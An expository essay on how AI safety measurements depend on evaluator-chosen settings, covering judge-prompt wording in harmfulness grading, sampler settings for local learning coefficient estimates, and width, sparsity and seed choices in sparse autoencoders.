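# Safety measurements that depend on expert tuning, and who can be trusted to run them

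## How a measurement can depend on its settings

AI safety evaluation measures what an AI system can do, how it tends to behave and what happens inside it, so that developers, auditors and governments can judge whether it is safe to use. The result often depends on choices the evaluator makes. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) had a second model grade the same stored answers from the language model DeepSeek V3 under twelve wordings of the grading instructions. The second model marked 13.3% of the answers as harmful under one wording and 37.5% under another.

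The answers responded to HarmBench, a standard set of 400 requests for harmful help, and all twelve wordings defined harm as specific, actionable information that enables the harmful act. Some wordings had the grading model assess an answer claim by claim, others had it give a single overall verdict, and half of the twelve gave it the role of an experienced safety expert. Rephrasing changed the results more than these design choices did. DeepSeek's rate varied by 20 percentage points across three wordings with the same structure and framing. Zhang also had the grader assess five other models, and some of them changed rank depending on the wording. GLM-5 was rated more harmful than Claude Sonnet 4.6 under one wording (7.9% against 5.8%) and less harmful under another (15.0% against 16.8%).

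The wording of the instructions is a setting, meaning a choice that the evaluator makes before or during a measurement and that the measured system does not fix. Machine-learning researchers usually call this a hyperparameter. Tuning is adjusting settings until the measurement performs well by some standard. The best standard is ground truth, the correct answer known independently of the measurement. For example, a thermometer maker can check a reading against the known temperature of melting ice. Zhang had no such reference, and acknowledges that the experiment shows that different wordings give different results, but not which wording is right. Human graders could help but might not settle the question, because, as Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position*, abstract concepts have no directly observable labels on which everyone agrees.

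### Behaviour and internals

A neural network, the kind of program behind current AI models, is a very long series of arithmetic operations. Its parameters are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed in ordinary use. Its activations are the intermediate numbers it computes as it processes an input, so they change from one input to the next.

A test of behaviour examines the outputs a model gives for a set of inputs. Zhang's experiment is an example, as is an exam in chemistry or hacking. A test of internals examines the model's parameters or activations. One example is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property such as deception.

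Researchers look inside a network partly because its behaviour leaves open how it works. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a critique of the statistics behind such work, notes that many different explanations can fit the same pattern of inputs and outputs. But internal measurements have a similar weakness, because a probe can show that information about a topic is present in the activations even when the network doesn't use it. Ground truth is also scarcer inside a network, since nobody has an answer key for a commercial model's activations as they would for a mathematics exam. Researchers can sometimes test the method on a reference model, whose relevant property they know because they built it in or can calculate it.

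### Reliability, validity and reproducibility

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result. Language models choose their words partly at random, and the temperature setting controls how random the choice is. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often a model flipped between refusing and complying when given the same harmful request repeatedly. The mean flip rate was 7.8% at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1. An evaluator who tests each request only once will mislabel some of them, and a second evaluator who does the same may mislabel different ones.

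A measurement is valid if it measures what the evaluator set out to measure, and it can be perfectly reliable without being valid. Alexander and Kling (2026), in *Validity Without Ground Truth*, asked six language models to advise a household on whether to vote for a water-quality policy at various levels of tax. In the first round, Claude Haiku 4.5 recommended a yes vote all 600 times, even when the tax was $3,000 a year for five years and the household's income was $75,000. When they asked it for the highest tax worth paying for a household with an income of $100,000, its median answers ranged from $575 to $1,650. The 600 identical votes were therefore a poor guide to the model's valuation of the policy.

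There is no known correct value for clean water, so Alexander and Kling used checks that economists developed for surveys. Support should fall as the tax rises, a larger improvement should be worth at least as much as a smaller one that it contains, and different ways of asking should lead to the same conclusion. The two newest models passed every test of the first two kinds that Alexander and Kling could score, yet the valuations from one of them, Claude Sonnet 5, averaged about four times those of human respondents. These checks can catch wrong answers, but a model that passes them may still be wrong.

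Measurement error is the gap between a score and the concept it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) explains that this error can be random or systematic. Repeating a test and averaging the results reduces the random error but not the systematic error. How to fix a test depends on whether it lacks validity or reliability. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) observes that an invalid test may still measure something else well, while an unreliable test may rest on a sound idea and need only better execution.

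Reproducibility means that another team gets the same answer, but definitions differ on what that team must do independently. The computing society ACM calls a result "reproduced" if the second team used the original team's materials and "replicated" if it built its own. Until 2020, ACM used the two words the other way round (*New Changes to Badging Terminology*, 2020). Metrologists use "reproducibility" for the more demanding case, and the international vocabulary published by JCGM, their joint committee for guides, lists different locations, operators and measuring systems among its conditions. The difference matters in practice. Zhang released all twelve wordings, so another team could take one of them, grade the same answers and get much the same percentage. That would confirm that Zhang calculated and reported the percentage correctly, but if the wording makes the grader too lenient,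 the second team's grades would be too lenient as well.

### Defining settings and instrument settings

Suppose two competent teams report different numbers for the same model. Whether one of them must have made a mistake depends on which settings they chose differently. A defining setting changes which quantity the team measures. An instrument setting leaves the quantity alone and moves the estimate towards or away from its true value. In symbols,

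result = q(d) + e(i),

where d stands for the defining settings, q(d) for the quantity they pick out, i for the instrument settings and e(i) for the error that comes with them. Teams with different d can disagree and both be right. If they share d and still disagree, at least one of them is off.

The token budget, the amount of text a model may read and produce on a task before the evaluator stops it, helps define what an evaluation measures. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, recommend reporting capability as a function of computing effort because a score at one million tokens measures something different from a score at ten million. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026), guidance from a ten-member network of governments, warns that the method of combining attempts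 also affects what is measured. If a model solves a task on one independent try in five, an evaluator can correctly report 20% by averaging over tries, or about 89% (1 − 0.8¹⁰) by counting the task as solved when any of ten tries succeeds.

Other sciences have long dealt with this problem. Metrologists call the quantity they intend to measure the measurand, and some measurands exist only relative to a procedure. CCQM (2019), the international committee for measurement in chemistry and biology, uses a definition under which only results from the same documented procedure are comparable. Its examples include pH and enzyme activity. Laboratories can compare enzyme activities because they have agreed on how to run the reaction, including a temperature of 37 °C. There is no such agreement for grain moisture. National oven methods differ widely in procedure and result, and the committee keeps grain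 moisture out of its database of recognised measurements. Much of AI evaluation similarly lacks agreed procedures. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released draft guidance for comment, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which described consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge".

The local learning coefficient measures how many directions in a network's parameters the data constrain near the trained solution. One sampler estimates it by moving through nearby parameter values in small, noisy steps. The step size is an instrument setting, so a bad choice gives a bad estimate but does not change the coefficient itself.

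Some settings both help define the quantity and act as a source of error, usually because the definition has left a gap. Mari (2006), in *On the Measurand Definition*, discusses the diameter of a drilled hole. "The diameter" is clear enough for rough work, but no hole is perfectly round, so in precise work whoever places the gauge also chooses which diameter to report. Zhang's grading instructions look similar. Across the twelve wordings, the rate of harmful answers to requests about copyright varied by 39.6 points, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 and harassment did not vary at all. It is debatable whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, and the answer seems to have changed a little with each wording. The wording therefore partly defined the quantity for copyright, while in the other categories it is easier to treat as a source of error.

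The distinction also affects who should make the choice. Wallach and colleagues separate debates about what a concept should mean from debates about how well an instrument captures it, and argue that debates about meaning should be open to policymakers, users and the people a system affects. For example, a legislator can reasonably have a view on how many tokens an attacker could afford, but few will have a view on step sizes.

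### Visible and silent failure

In Zhang's experiment, 4.6% of the grading model's outputs were so malformed that Zhang's software could not read a verdict from them. This failure was visible, so Zhang could count the bad outputs and set them aside. The other 27,485 judgments produced ordinary-looking percentages. If one of the wordings made the grader far too lenient, no one could tell from the figure of 13.3%. That would be a silent failure, in which a badly set measurement returns a plausible wrong number.

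The best-known example comes from brain imaging. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and ran a standard analysis. Parts of the salmon's brain seemed to respond to the emotions in the photographs, because the analysis made many comparisons without correcting for their number. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a similar result for BERT, a language model. The experimenters set BERT's parameters at random, so that it had learned nothing, and fed it 300 sentences from film reviews. They then trained a probe on its activations to tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The probe did better than guessing, because even a random model's activations carry traces of the input words. Someone who ran the probe only on a trained model might have taken its accuracy as evidence that the model understood sentiment.

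Tests of behaviour can fail just as silently. The *Best Practice* guidance describes providers serving models in a degraded state, for instance with parameters rounded too coarsely or the wrong formatting around each message, and notes that this is hard to detect from aggregate results. In a test for dangerous capabilities, such a fault will usually lower the score, which can make a dangerous model look harmless.

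Readers can often spot a visible failure themselves, but when a measurement fails silently they have a number, perhaps a list of settings, and no way to tell from these that anything is wrong. The person who ran the test saw the raw outputs, the abandoned runs and the odd value that prompted a change of settings. The reader therefore has to trust that person to have been skilled enough to notice a fault and candid enough to report it, and many people have one of these qualities without the other.

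### Choices that follow the data

A candid evaluator can still steer a result without knowing it. Psychologists use the term "researcher degrees of freedom" for the choices about collecting, excluding and analysing data that a study leaves to the researcher. Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, explain how these choices mislead even a researcher who runs only one analysis.

Gelman and Loken imagine a study of whether Democrats do better on a mathematics test when the problems concern health care, and Republicans when the problems concern the military. The pattern might appear only among men, who may be more ideological, or only among women, who may be more sensitive to context, and either result would fit the theory. The researcher looks at the data, runs the one comparison that makes sense in light of them and reports a significant result. Gelman and Loken write an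 analysis fixed in advance as T(y; φ), where y is the data and φ the set of choices. The researcher's analysis was instead T(y; φ(y)), because the choices depended on the data. A p-value measures how often chance alone would produce a result at least this strong, assuming that the researcher would have run the same analysis on whatever data came up. That assumption is false here, so the p-value overstates the evidence, even though the researcher did not search through dozens of tests for the best one. Gelman and Loken regret terms such as "p-hacking" because honest researchers who hear them conclude that the problem does not apply to their own work.

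Tuning can also bias a measurement towards the result the evaluator expects. Say an evaluator expects a new model to score about as well as the last one, but it scores far lower. The evaluator reads the transcripts, finds a formatting fault, fixes it and reruns the test. Had the first score been as expected, the evaluator would have stopped there, even if the test had a fault. Each step is good practice, and the *Best Practice* guidance itself tells evaluators to compare early results with the developer's published scores and investigate substantial discrepancies. But checking only unexpected results catches errors that push a score away from the expected one and misses errors that push it closer. The expectation may also come from the company whose model is being tested.

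Experiments on language models involve unusually many design and analysis choices. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, tested whether models show anchoring, the human tendency to let an estimate drift towards a number mentioned beforehand. Varying the model family, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and a few other choices gave 2,430 versions of the experiment, with measured effects ranging from strongly negative to strongly positive. A researcher could have picked three models that all showed the human pattern and presented them as a robustness check. Recruitment costs somewhat limit this kind of search in studies of human subjects, but running another version with a language model takes seconds and costs pennies, and the researcher can leave the discarded versions out of the published paper.

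How much harm this does depends on the size of the difference being measured. Gelman and Loken concede that the problem would be minor where real differences are large and measurements precise, and Zhang's figures support this. DeepSeek V3 had the highest harmful rate of the six models under all twelve wordings, so the choice of wording could not have changed its rank. But the order of GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the wording, so an evaluator with a preference, conscious or not, could have obtained either result.

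## Sampler settings in estimates of the local learning coefficient

Training data leave many of a neural network's parameters partly free. For example, if a network uses only the sum of two parameters, raising one and lowering the other by the same amount doesn't change the network's output. The local learning coefficient (LLC) summarises how much of this freedom remains at any point during training, including the end. Unlike the harmfulness of an answer, the LLC has an exact mathematical definition, so an estimate of it can be clearly wrong. Estimates depend heavily on the settings of the program that produces them.

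### What the coefficient measures

Training adjusts a network's parameters to reduce the loss, which measures how badly the network predicts its training data. Suppose training has reached a point w* where no small change lowers the loss any further. Take all the nearby parameter values whose loss exceeds the minimum by less than a small tolerance ε, and call the volume they fill V(ε). As the tolerance shrinks, the volume shrinks with it, and Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define the LLC as the exponent λ in the law that it follows:

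V(ε) ≈ c · ε^λ

Here c is a constant, and the formula has an extra logarithmic factor for some networks. A network with two parameters and loss w₁² + w₂² has a disc-shaped low-loss region with area proportional to ε, so λ is 1. If the loss is (w₁ + w₂)², the region is a strip whose width is proportional to the square root of ε, so λ is ½. Each independent direction in which the loss rises quadratically adds one half to the LLC, a direction in which it rises only as the fourth power adds a quarter, and a direction in which it stays constant adds nothing. If the loss rises quadratically in all d directions, the LLC is d/2, and real networks fall below this.

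Researchers are interested in the LLC mainly because it changes as a network learns. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo 53. Such networks often "grok", meaning that they memorise their training examples early and much later abruptly start to answer unseen examples correctly. Accuracy on the training examples hardly changed during this shift, but the estimated LLC, calculated from the training data alone, rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on unseen examples climbed.

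A developer would like a similar signal for a large model, one that shows a capability is forming before any test for it exists. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) gives this as a reason to measure the geometry of the loss throughout training. Interpreting a model's components by hand has to be redone for each task and stage of training, whereas a program can repeat a geometric measurement over all of them. Other groups have already applied the LLC and related methods to models with up to 9 billion parameters.

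### The estimator and its settings

The only general way to compute an LLC exactly is an algebraic procedure called resolution of singularities, which is intractable for most networks. Lau and colleagues therefore estimate it by disturbing the parameters and recording how much the loss goes up:

estimate = nβ × (average loss over the sampled parameters − loss at w*)

Here n is the number of training examples, and β is a setting called the inverse temperature. If the low-loss region around w* is wide, the disturbed parameters mostly stay inside it, so the average loss barely rises and the estimate is small.

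The usual way to draw the samples is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at w* and repeats one update many times:

new w = w − (s/2) · [nβ · g + γ · (w − w*)] + √s · z

In this update, g is the slope of the loss on a small random batch of data, s is the step size and z is random noise. The term with g pulls the parameters towards lower loss. The term with γ, the localisation strength, pulls them back towards w*, and the noise moves them randomly. The evaluator discards the first steps of each run, the burn-in, because the samples have not yet settled. The remaining steps are the draws, and each independent run is a chain.

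The table compares the values Cullen and colleagues used with those in *From Global to Local* (Hitchcock and Hoogland, 2025), which tested samplers on networks whose LLC is known.

| Setting | What it controls | Grokking study | Benchmark with known answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverse temperature times n (nβ) | How strongly samples favour low loss | 30 | About 72,000 |
| Localisation (γ) | Pull back towards w* | 5 | 1 |
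| Step size (s) | Length of each move | 0.0001 | Varied |
| Burn-in | Early steps discarded | 100 | 45,000 |
| Draws | Steps averaged in each chain | 600 | 5,000 |
| Chains | Independent runs | 3 | 1 |

Inverse temperature and localisation determine which distribution the samples should come from. Step size, burn-in, draws and chains are instrument settings because they affect only how faithfully the sampler reproduces that distribution. Cullen and colleagues divide the settings in the same way. Ji and colleagues similarly separate the settings that specify their measurement from one that affects only how efficiently they sample it.

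Inverse temperature and localisation can be defining settings or instrument settings, depending on what the evaluator claims to report. If the evaluator reports "the average rise in loss at this temperature and this localisation", both are defining settings. The LLC itself is the exponent in a limit, and neither setting appears in its definition. An evaluator who reports a number as the LLC therefore has to treat both as instrument settings and choose values that bring the estimate close to that limit.

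### A ranking that depends on the settings

A simplified case shows what can go wrong even with a perfect sampler. Suppose the loss rises as ½mu² when the parameters move a distance u in some direction, where m is the curvature in that direction. The samples then follow a bell curve with variance 1/(nβm + γ), so the loss rises on average by ½m/(nβm + γ). Multiply this by nβ, write t for nβ/γ and add up the directions. The result is a formula that Ji and colleagues give for a loss of this shape:

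estimate = ½ × sum over directions of tm/(1 + tm)

A direction adds nearly 1/2 to the estimated LLC when its curvature is far above 1/t, and almost nothing when its curvature is far below 1/t. If model A has 3 constrained directions, each with curvature 100, and model B has 10, each with curvature 0.1, their true LLCs are 1.5 and 5.

| | Estimate at t = 0.1 | Estimate at t = 1,000 | True LLC |
|---|---|---|---|
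| Model A | 1.36 | 1.50 | 1.5 |
| Model B | 0.05 | 4.95 | 5 |

At t = 0.1, model A appears far more constrained than model B, but at t = 1,000 the order reverses. The estimates cross near t = 4.3. An evaluator who used t = 0.1 for both models would rank them wrongly, even with every setting held constant.

The reason is that the formula measures different things at its two ends. When t is small, the estimate is close to ½t times the sum of all the curvatures, which is 300 for model A and 1 for model B. When t is large, it counts the constrained directions and ignores how steep they are. The settings in the table above give a t of 6 for the grokking study and about 72,000 for the benchmark, so the first discounts any direction with a curvature around 0.17 or less, while the second still counts curvatures thousands of times smaller. (Curvatures in different networks are not strictly comparable,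 because they depend on the scale of the parameters and of the loss.)

Model B's estimate levels off near the right answer once t is large enough. Ji and colleagues found no such plateau in Pythia-1B, an open language model with about a billion parameters. They calculated the curvatures of all 144 of its components at 154 stages of training, on a task in which the model must close nested brackets correctly. The curvatures ranged from large to tiny without a gap. Between t = 10,000 and t = 1,000,000, the estimate kept growing, roughly as t to the power 0.6. An estimate for a component like this means little without the value of t used.

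The two ends of the formula also differed in how well they showed whether a component was becoming more important, which someone monitoring training would want to know. Ji and colleagues had removed components and observed the effect on the model's predictions, and so identified 26 that carry out the bracket task. For these 26, changes in total curvature from one stage to the next tracked changes in the effect of removal fairly well, with a median correlation of 0.56. The count at t = 1,000,000 hardly tracked them (0.09). These components mostly grew in importance by becoming steeper in directions that the data already constrained, which a count does not measure.

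LLC estimates also depend on the units used to measure distance. Lau and colleagues prove that the true LLC stays the same under any smooth, reversible relabelling of the parameters, but the pull of γ depends on how far the parameters have moved in the chosen units. Ji and colleagues first measured each movement relative to the typical size of the weights around it, and the estimates for the finished model had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the effect of removing each component. With raw units, the correlation was 0.86. On brackets in natural text, it was 0.16 with the relative units and 0.56 with the raw ones. They changed the overall size of the movements at the same time, so the units may not account for the whole difference, but a reader who saw only one of these figures would be misled about how well the method works.

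Cullen and colleagues repeatedly estimated the LLC of one trained network, changing only γ and the step size, and the estimates varied by orders of magnitude. The formula predicts that, at small t, a tenfold increase in γ cuts the estimate tenfold. They had also derived a theoretical LLC for such networks, ½K(3p − 1), where K is the network's width and p is the modulus. For their standard network, with a width of 1,024 and a modulus of 53, this comes to 80,896. Because the estimates depended so heavily on the sampler, they could not usefully compare the absolute numbers. They instead tested whether the estimates rose linearly with both K and p, as the theoretical LLC does, and found that they did.

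### Tests on networks with known coefficients

Nobody can currently prove which settings are right. Existing proofs that SGLD samples from the right distribution assume that the slope of the loss grows in a controlled way as the parameters move away from the minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland show that this assumption fails for deep linear networks with two or more layers. A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in sequence, with nothing in between, so it can compute only what a single matrix could. But many combinations of matrices have the same product, which gives the network the kind of freedom that the LLC measures.

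In 2024 the mathematician Miki Aoyagi derived a formula for the LLC of these networks. Hitchcock and Hoogland generated networks of four sizes, from about 100,000 to 100 million parameters, with 100 learning problems in each test. They ran five samplers on them over a range of step sizes and compared each estimate with the true value from Aoyagi's formula.

Every sampler was about right on average at some step size. But on the largest networks, a significant fraction of plain SGLD's runs broke down at those step sizes and returned no estimate. Two variants, RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD, were accurate over a wider range of step sizes, and their errors varied less between networks. RMSProp-SGLD adjusts each parameter's step according to the size of its recent gradients, and Adam-SGLD also smooths the gradients over time. The variants' advantage was less clear for the smallest networks, which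 may mean that the best sampler depends on model size.

RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD were about equally accurate on networks with known answers, but they failed differently when the step size was too large. RMSProp-SGLD produced spikes in the loss and estimates orders of magnitude above d/2, which no LLC can exceed. Adam-SGLD got worse gradually, with no obvious sign in its loss, so it failed silently in the sense of the previous section. Hitchcock and Hoogland count RMSProp-SGLD's sudden collapse in its favour, because an evaluator can notice it without knowing the true value.

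Hitchcock and Hoogland saw something similar in a small language model with four layers. RMSProp-SGLD gave consistent curves over a wider range of step sizes than plain SGLD, and returned error values when the step was too large. They warn that plain SGLD might instead return plausible but inaccurate results. The experiment had no true value to compare against, so it could show consistency but not accuracy. They also acknowledge that deep linear networks may lack some kinds of freedom found in other networks. A step size that works on deep linear networks is therefore a reasonable starting point for a language model, but it is not guaranteed to work there.

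### How far the samples travel

The LLC describes the immediate surroundings of w*, so the samples need to stay where the network still behaves much as it does at w*. To check whether they do, Ji and colleagues ran SGLD on five components of Pythia-1B and on the whole model, at four stages of training, and recorded how far the weights moved. With the settings from their own first survey of the model, the median movement was 4.76 times the typical size of a weight. For the whole model at the end of training, the loss on closing brackets rose from 1.38 to 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all tokens in the vocabulary would give about 10.83, so the samples came from a network that had lost nearly all its ability to predict closing brackets.

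None of the 48 chains run at standard settings from widely used software for LLC estimation ended in the region where predictions stayed roughly the same. At the smaller step size, nearly all the estimates were negative, with a median of −172 at one inverse temperature and −544 at another. A true LLC cannot be negative. These estimates were negative because the trained model was not at a minimum for the bracket task, so SGLD in effect trained it further and the loss fell below its starting value. At the larger step size, the runs for the whole model diverged.

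Increasing γ did not fix this either. Ji and colleagues calculate that holding the weights within 5% of their typical size would require a γ of about 700,000. At that strength, the pull towards w* overwhelms the slope of the loss, so the samples reflect the evaluator's choice of γ and almost nothing about the model. They concluded that no tuning would keep the chain in the right region, and switched to methods that impose the region directly.

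A negative LLC is a visible failure, but the first survey is more worrying because its estimates tracked something real. During training, they rose along with the model's internal record of how far back the last unclosed bracket was, with a correlation of 0.46 after controlling for the overall loss, the size of the weights and the stage of training. None of the measurements that stayed close to w* tracked this record. Someone who saw only the correlation could easily have taken it to confirm that the LLC was detecting a new capability. But the samples were too far from w* to measure the LLC, and Ji and colleagues interpret the estimates as reflecting how the loss grows at that distance.

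Burn-in had a large effect in the same survey. When Ji and colleagues averaged only the last 60 of each chain's 160 steps instead of all of them, the estimates rose by a median factor of 1.89. The ranking of the components scarcely changed, with a median correlation of 0.994. In 90.5% of cases, the average loss was higher in the second half of those 60 steps than in the first, so the chains had not settled, and longer ones would presumably have given even higher estimates.

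### Reading the loss trace

Evaluators choose settings by trying several and checking the loss trace, a plot of the loss at each step of a chain. In a healthy trace, the loss climbs from its starting value and then fluctuates around a steady level. If the loss stays near its starting value, the step size may be too small, and the estimate will be close to zero whatever the true LLC is. If the loss is still climbing at the end, the chain needs a longer burn-in. Spikes suggest the step size is too large, and a loss below the starting value suggests w* was not a minimum.

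Choosing these settings is partly a tacit skill. The rules above leave open how flat a trace must be to count as steady and how many spikes are too many. The settings also interact: a larger γ steadies the chain but changes the distribution being sampled, and a larger nβ gives the loss gradient more weight, which may require a smaller step. An evaluator who has looked at hundreds of traces can adjust all three together, but may find it hard to explain why one combination looked better than another.

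*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues, 2026) estimates susceptibilities, which measure how a network responds to a small change in the distribution of its training data. This requires the same kind of sampling as estimating the LLC. Hitchcock, Delaney and colleagues write that step size, γ and nβ must be tuned jointly to keep the sampling stable, and that they did not systematically study how robust their results are to these settings.

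They offer two reasons to trust the results anyway. First, they chose the settings by how well the sampler ran, using diagnostics that do not involve the susceptibility. This guards against the problem that Gelman and Loken describe, in which the data shape the choice of method. Ji and colleagues similarly fixed the settings of their main sampler on small trial runs before comparing its estimates with the effects of removing components.

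The other reason is that a prediction came true. Hitchcock and colleagues trained a model to generate grids in which a path of occupied squares connects the bottom to the top. The susceptibilities suggested that the model would learn to do this faster from sparser grids. They retrained the model on data weighted towards sparser or denser grids, and the sparser data did work better. This is good evidence that the measurement captured something useful about these models. It is weaker evidence about the size of the susceptibilities, since many different values would have led to the same prediction.

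Evaluators can replace some of the judgement with statistics. Ji and colleagues ran four chains for each of their main measurements and applied a standard test of whether the chains agree, which all 288 measurements passed. But neither such a test nor an expert inspecting the trace can detect a poor choice of t. In the worked example, a sampler at t = 0.1 would produce a steady trace for model B and its chains would agree, but the estimate would be 0.05 instead of 5. A sweep over t would expose the error, because the estimate would keep rising as t increased. A test on a network with a known LLC could also expose it, if that network had similar curvatures.

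### Whether comparisons survive

Most researchers who use the LLC would say they do not need its absolute value. Lau and colleagues estimated it for ResNet18, an image classifier whose true LLC is unknown, and recommend comparing estimates between models that share a context. They varied one feature of the training at a time and found that higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum each led to lower estimates and better accuracy on new images. Based on their own sweeps, Cullen and colleagues also recommend relative comparisons, with the sampler settings held constant.

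There is good evidence that sampler settings affect the order of estimates less than their values. Averaging over a different part of the chain nearly doubled the estimates for Pythia-1B without changing their order. Hitchcock and Hoogland counted how often a sampler put two networks in the right order, and found that RMSProp-SGLD and Adam-SGLD did this well even at step sizes too small for accurate values. However, their networks differed widely in depth and width, which probably made them easier to order than successive stages of the same network.

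Ji and colleagues also tested the settings that define the measurement. For 18 components, they changed the inverse temperature or the permitted distance from w* by a factor of two, and the rank correlation with the original order stayed between 0.975 and 1. This provides limited reassurance because they made the changes around t = 10, in their units, where the estimate for nearly every component was still proportional to t. Changing t there multiplies all the estimates by about the same factor, so their order could hardly change. The test did not extend to the much larger values of t at which the estimate starts to count directions. In the worked example, doubling t from 0.1 to 0.2 preserves the order of the two models, but doubling it from 3 to 6 reverses the order.

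The formula also gives two models the same ranking at every t if, with each model's curvatures listed from largest to smallest, every entry in one list is at least as large as the matching entry in the other. The model with the larger entries then has the higher estimate. The ranking can reverse only when one model has steeper directions and the other has more of them, as with models A and B.

Something like this can happen within a single training run. Cullen and colleagues tracked both the LLC and the total curvature of their grokking networks. The two rose and fell together until the networks had learned to answer unseen examples. After that, the estimated LLC kept falling while the total curvature began to rise. Cullen and colleagues suggest that the networks were losing constrained directions while the remaining ones grew steeper. Their settings correspond to a t of 6. If the quadratic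 formula holds for these networks, an evaluator who used a much smaller, constant t would have seen the estimate rise over the same period and might have reported that the networks were becoming more complex.

An evaluator can guard against this by repeating the comparison at values of t spanning several orders of magnitude. With SGLD, that means retuning the step size at each value, and some values may have no stable step size. Ji and colleagues avoided this problem by calculating the curvatures directly, which gave them the quadratic part of the estimate at every t without sampling. Close to w*, the remainder was typically 0.03% of the estimate at t = 10,000. They calculated the curvatures for more than 22,000 combinations of component and training stage, so the method is feasible for a model with a billion parameters, though they tried it on only one model and one artificial task.

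## Width, sparsity and random seed in sparse autoencoders

The LLC condenses a network, or one of its components, into a single number, so an evaluator cannot use it to find out which concepts a model represents. Researchers have mostly used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for that. An SAE is a second network that rewrites each of the model's activations as a combination of a few items, called latents, from a large dictionary. Many latents seem to correspond to recognisable concepts, such as percentages or adverbs of frequency, and an auditor might look for one that corresponds to deception. But the latents an SAE learns depend on the size of the dictionary, the number of latents that may be active at once, and even the random numbers used to start training. No formula gives the correct dictionary for a language model, whereas Aoyagi's formula gives the correct LLC for deep linear networks.

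### From activations to labels

An SAE takes in one activation x, a list of numbers from one layer of the model for one token (a word or part of a word). The encoder turns x into a much longer list f, with one entry for each latent and nearly all entries zero. The decoder then tries to rebuild x from f. Each latent has its own direction, and the decoder adds up the directions of the active latents in proportion to their entries. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, write this as

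f = σ(W_enc · x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec · f + b_dec

where x̂ is the approximate copy, the W's are matrices, the b's are constants and σ is the function that sets most entries to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to reduce

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · S(f)

The squared distance between x and x̂ measures the copy's error, and S(f) penalizes the use of many latents. A larger λ gives a sparser description and a less accurate copy. A popular variant, the TopK SAE, fixes the sparsity directly by keeping the k largest entries of f, for example 64 out of 16,384, and setting the rest to zero.

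Training a sparse autoencoder produces latents without labels. A person can label a latent by reading the passages that activate it and describing what they have in common, but there can be tens of thousands of latents, so researchers usually have a language model do this. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) showed Llama 3.1 70B 40 examples for each latent and asked for a short explanation. They then tested whether the model could use each explanation to tell 100 passages that activated the latent from 100 that did not. Guessing would score 0.5. The average explanation scored 0.72, and a quarter scored below 0.62, so many labels fit their latents only loosely. An auditor who searches the labels for "deception" will therefore find only the latents where the labelling model noticed it.

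### Width

The width of an SAE is the number of latents in its dictionary. Wider SAEs usually reconstruct activations more accurately, but they also divide the same material among more specific latents, which researchers call feature splitting. Leask and colleagues recount an early example involving base64, a way of writing data as ordinary characters. A single base64 latent in one SAE split into three in a larger SAE, for letters, digits and encoded text. Larger SAEs can also contain latents that smaller ones lack, such as latents for particular chemical elements.

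Leask and colleagues developed SAE stitching to tell these cases apart. They added a latent from a larger SAE to a smaller one and measured whether the smaller SAE's reconstruction of the model's activations improved. If it did, the smaller SAE had been missing that information. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had the information and the added latent duplicated it. They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model.

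Testing every combination would have taken too long, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Latents whose similarity to their closest match in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to improve the copy, while those with closer matches tended to harm it. Each time they moved to a larger SAE, they found latents of both types. The cut-off is also a setting, and after exploring the data they chose 0.4 instead of 0.7 for two SAEs of Google's Gemma 2.

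Some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which simple splitting would not produce. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of coloured shapes. An SAE with six latents can have one for each of three colours and three shapes, and it represents a blue square with two active latents. With nine latents, it can have one for each combination, so a blue square needs only one active latent. The sparsity penalty therefore favours the nine combinations, even though colour and shape are the simpler concepts.

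Leask and colleagues found the same thing in practice by training meta-SAEs, which take the latent directions of one SAE as input and break them down further. A latent for Einstein decomposed into latents for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. So a small SAE misses some features, and a large one has latents that combine several features. They conclude that the choice of width is subjective, and advise researchers to try several widths and keep the one that suits their task.

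If there is no single correct dictionary, width is part of what "the features of this model" means, because each width produces a different list. Whether the model represents deception at all doesn't depend on the width, but a badly chosen width can keep an auditor from finding the answer.

### Sparsity and absorption

The pressure to use few latents also causes absorption. Paulo and Belrose give an example from earlier work, in which an SAE has one latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the SAE can use one fewer active latent by building the general direction into the specific one and leaving the general latent off. Someone who saw the general latent respond to "lamp", "letter" and "London" would reasonably conclude that it detects all words that start with L. The passages that activate it would not reveal the exception, because it stays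 off for "lion".

According to benchmark results that Paulo and Belrose cite, absorption gets worse when fewer latents are allowed to be active. An evaluator could respond by raising k, the number of active latents, but Paulo and Belrose found that a higher k made SAEs depend more on their random seed.

### Random seed

The seed determines the random values from which training starts. Evaluators have no reason to prefer the features found with one seed over those found with another, so any change in the dictionary between seeds is arbitrary.

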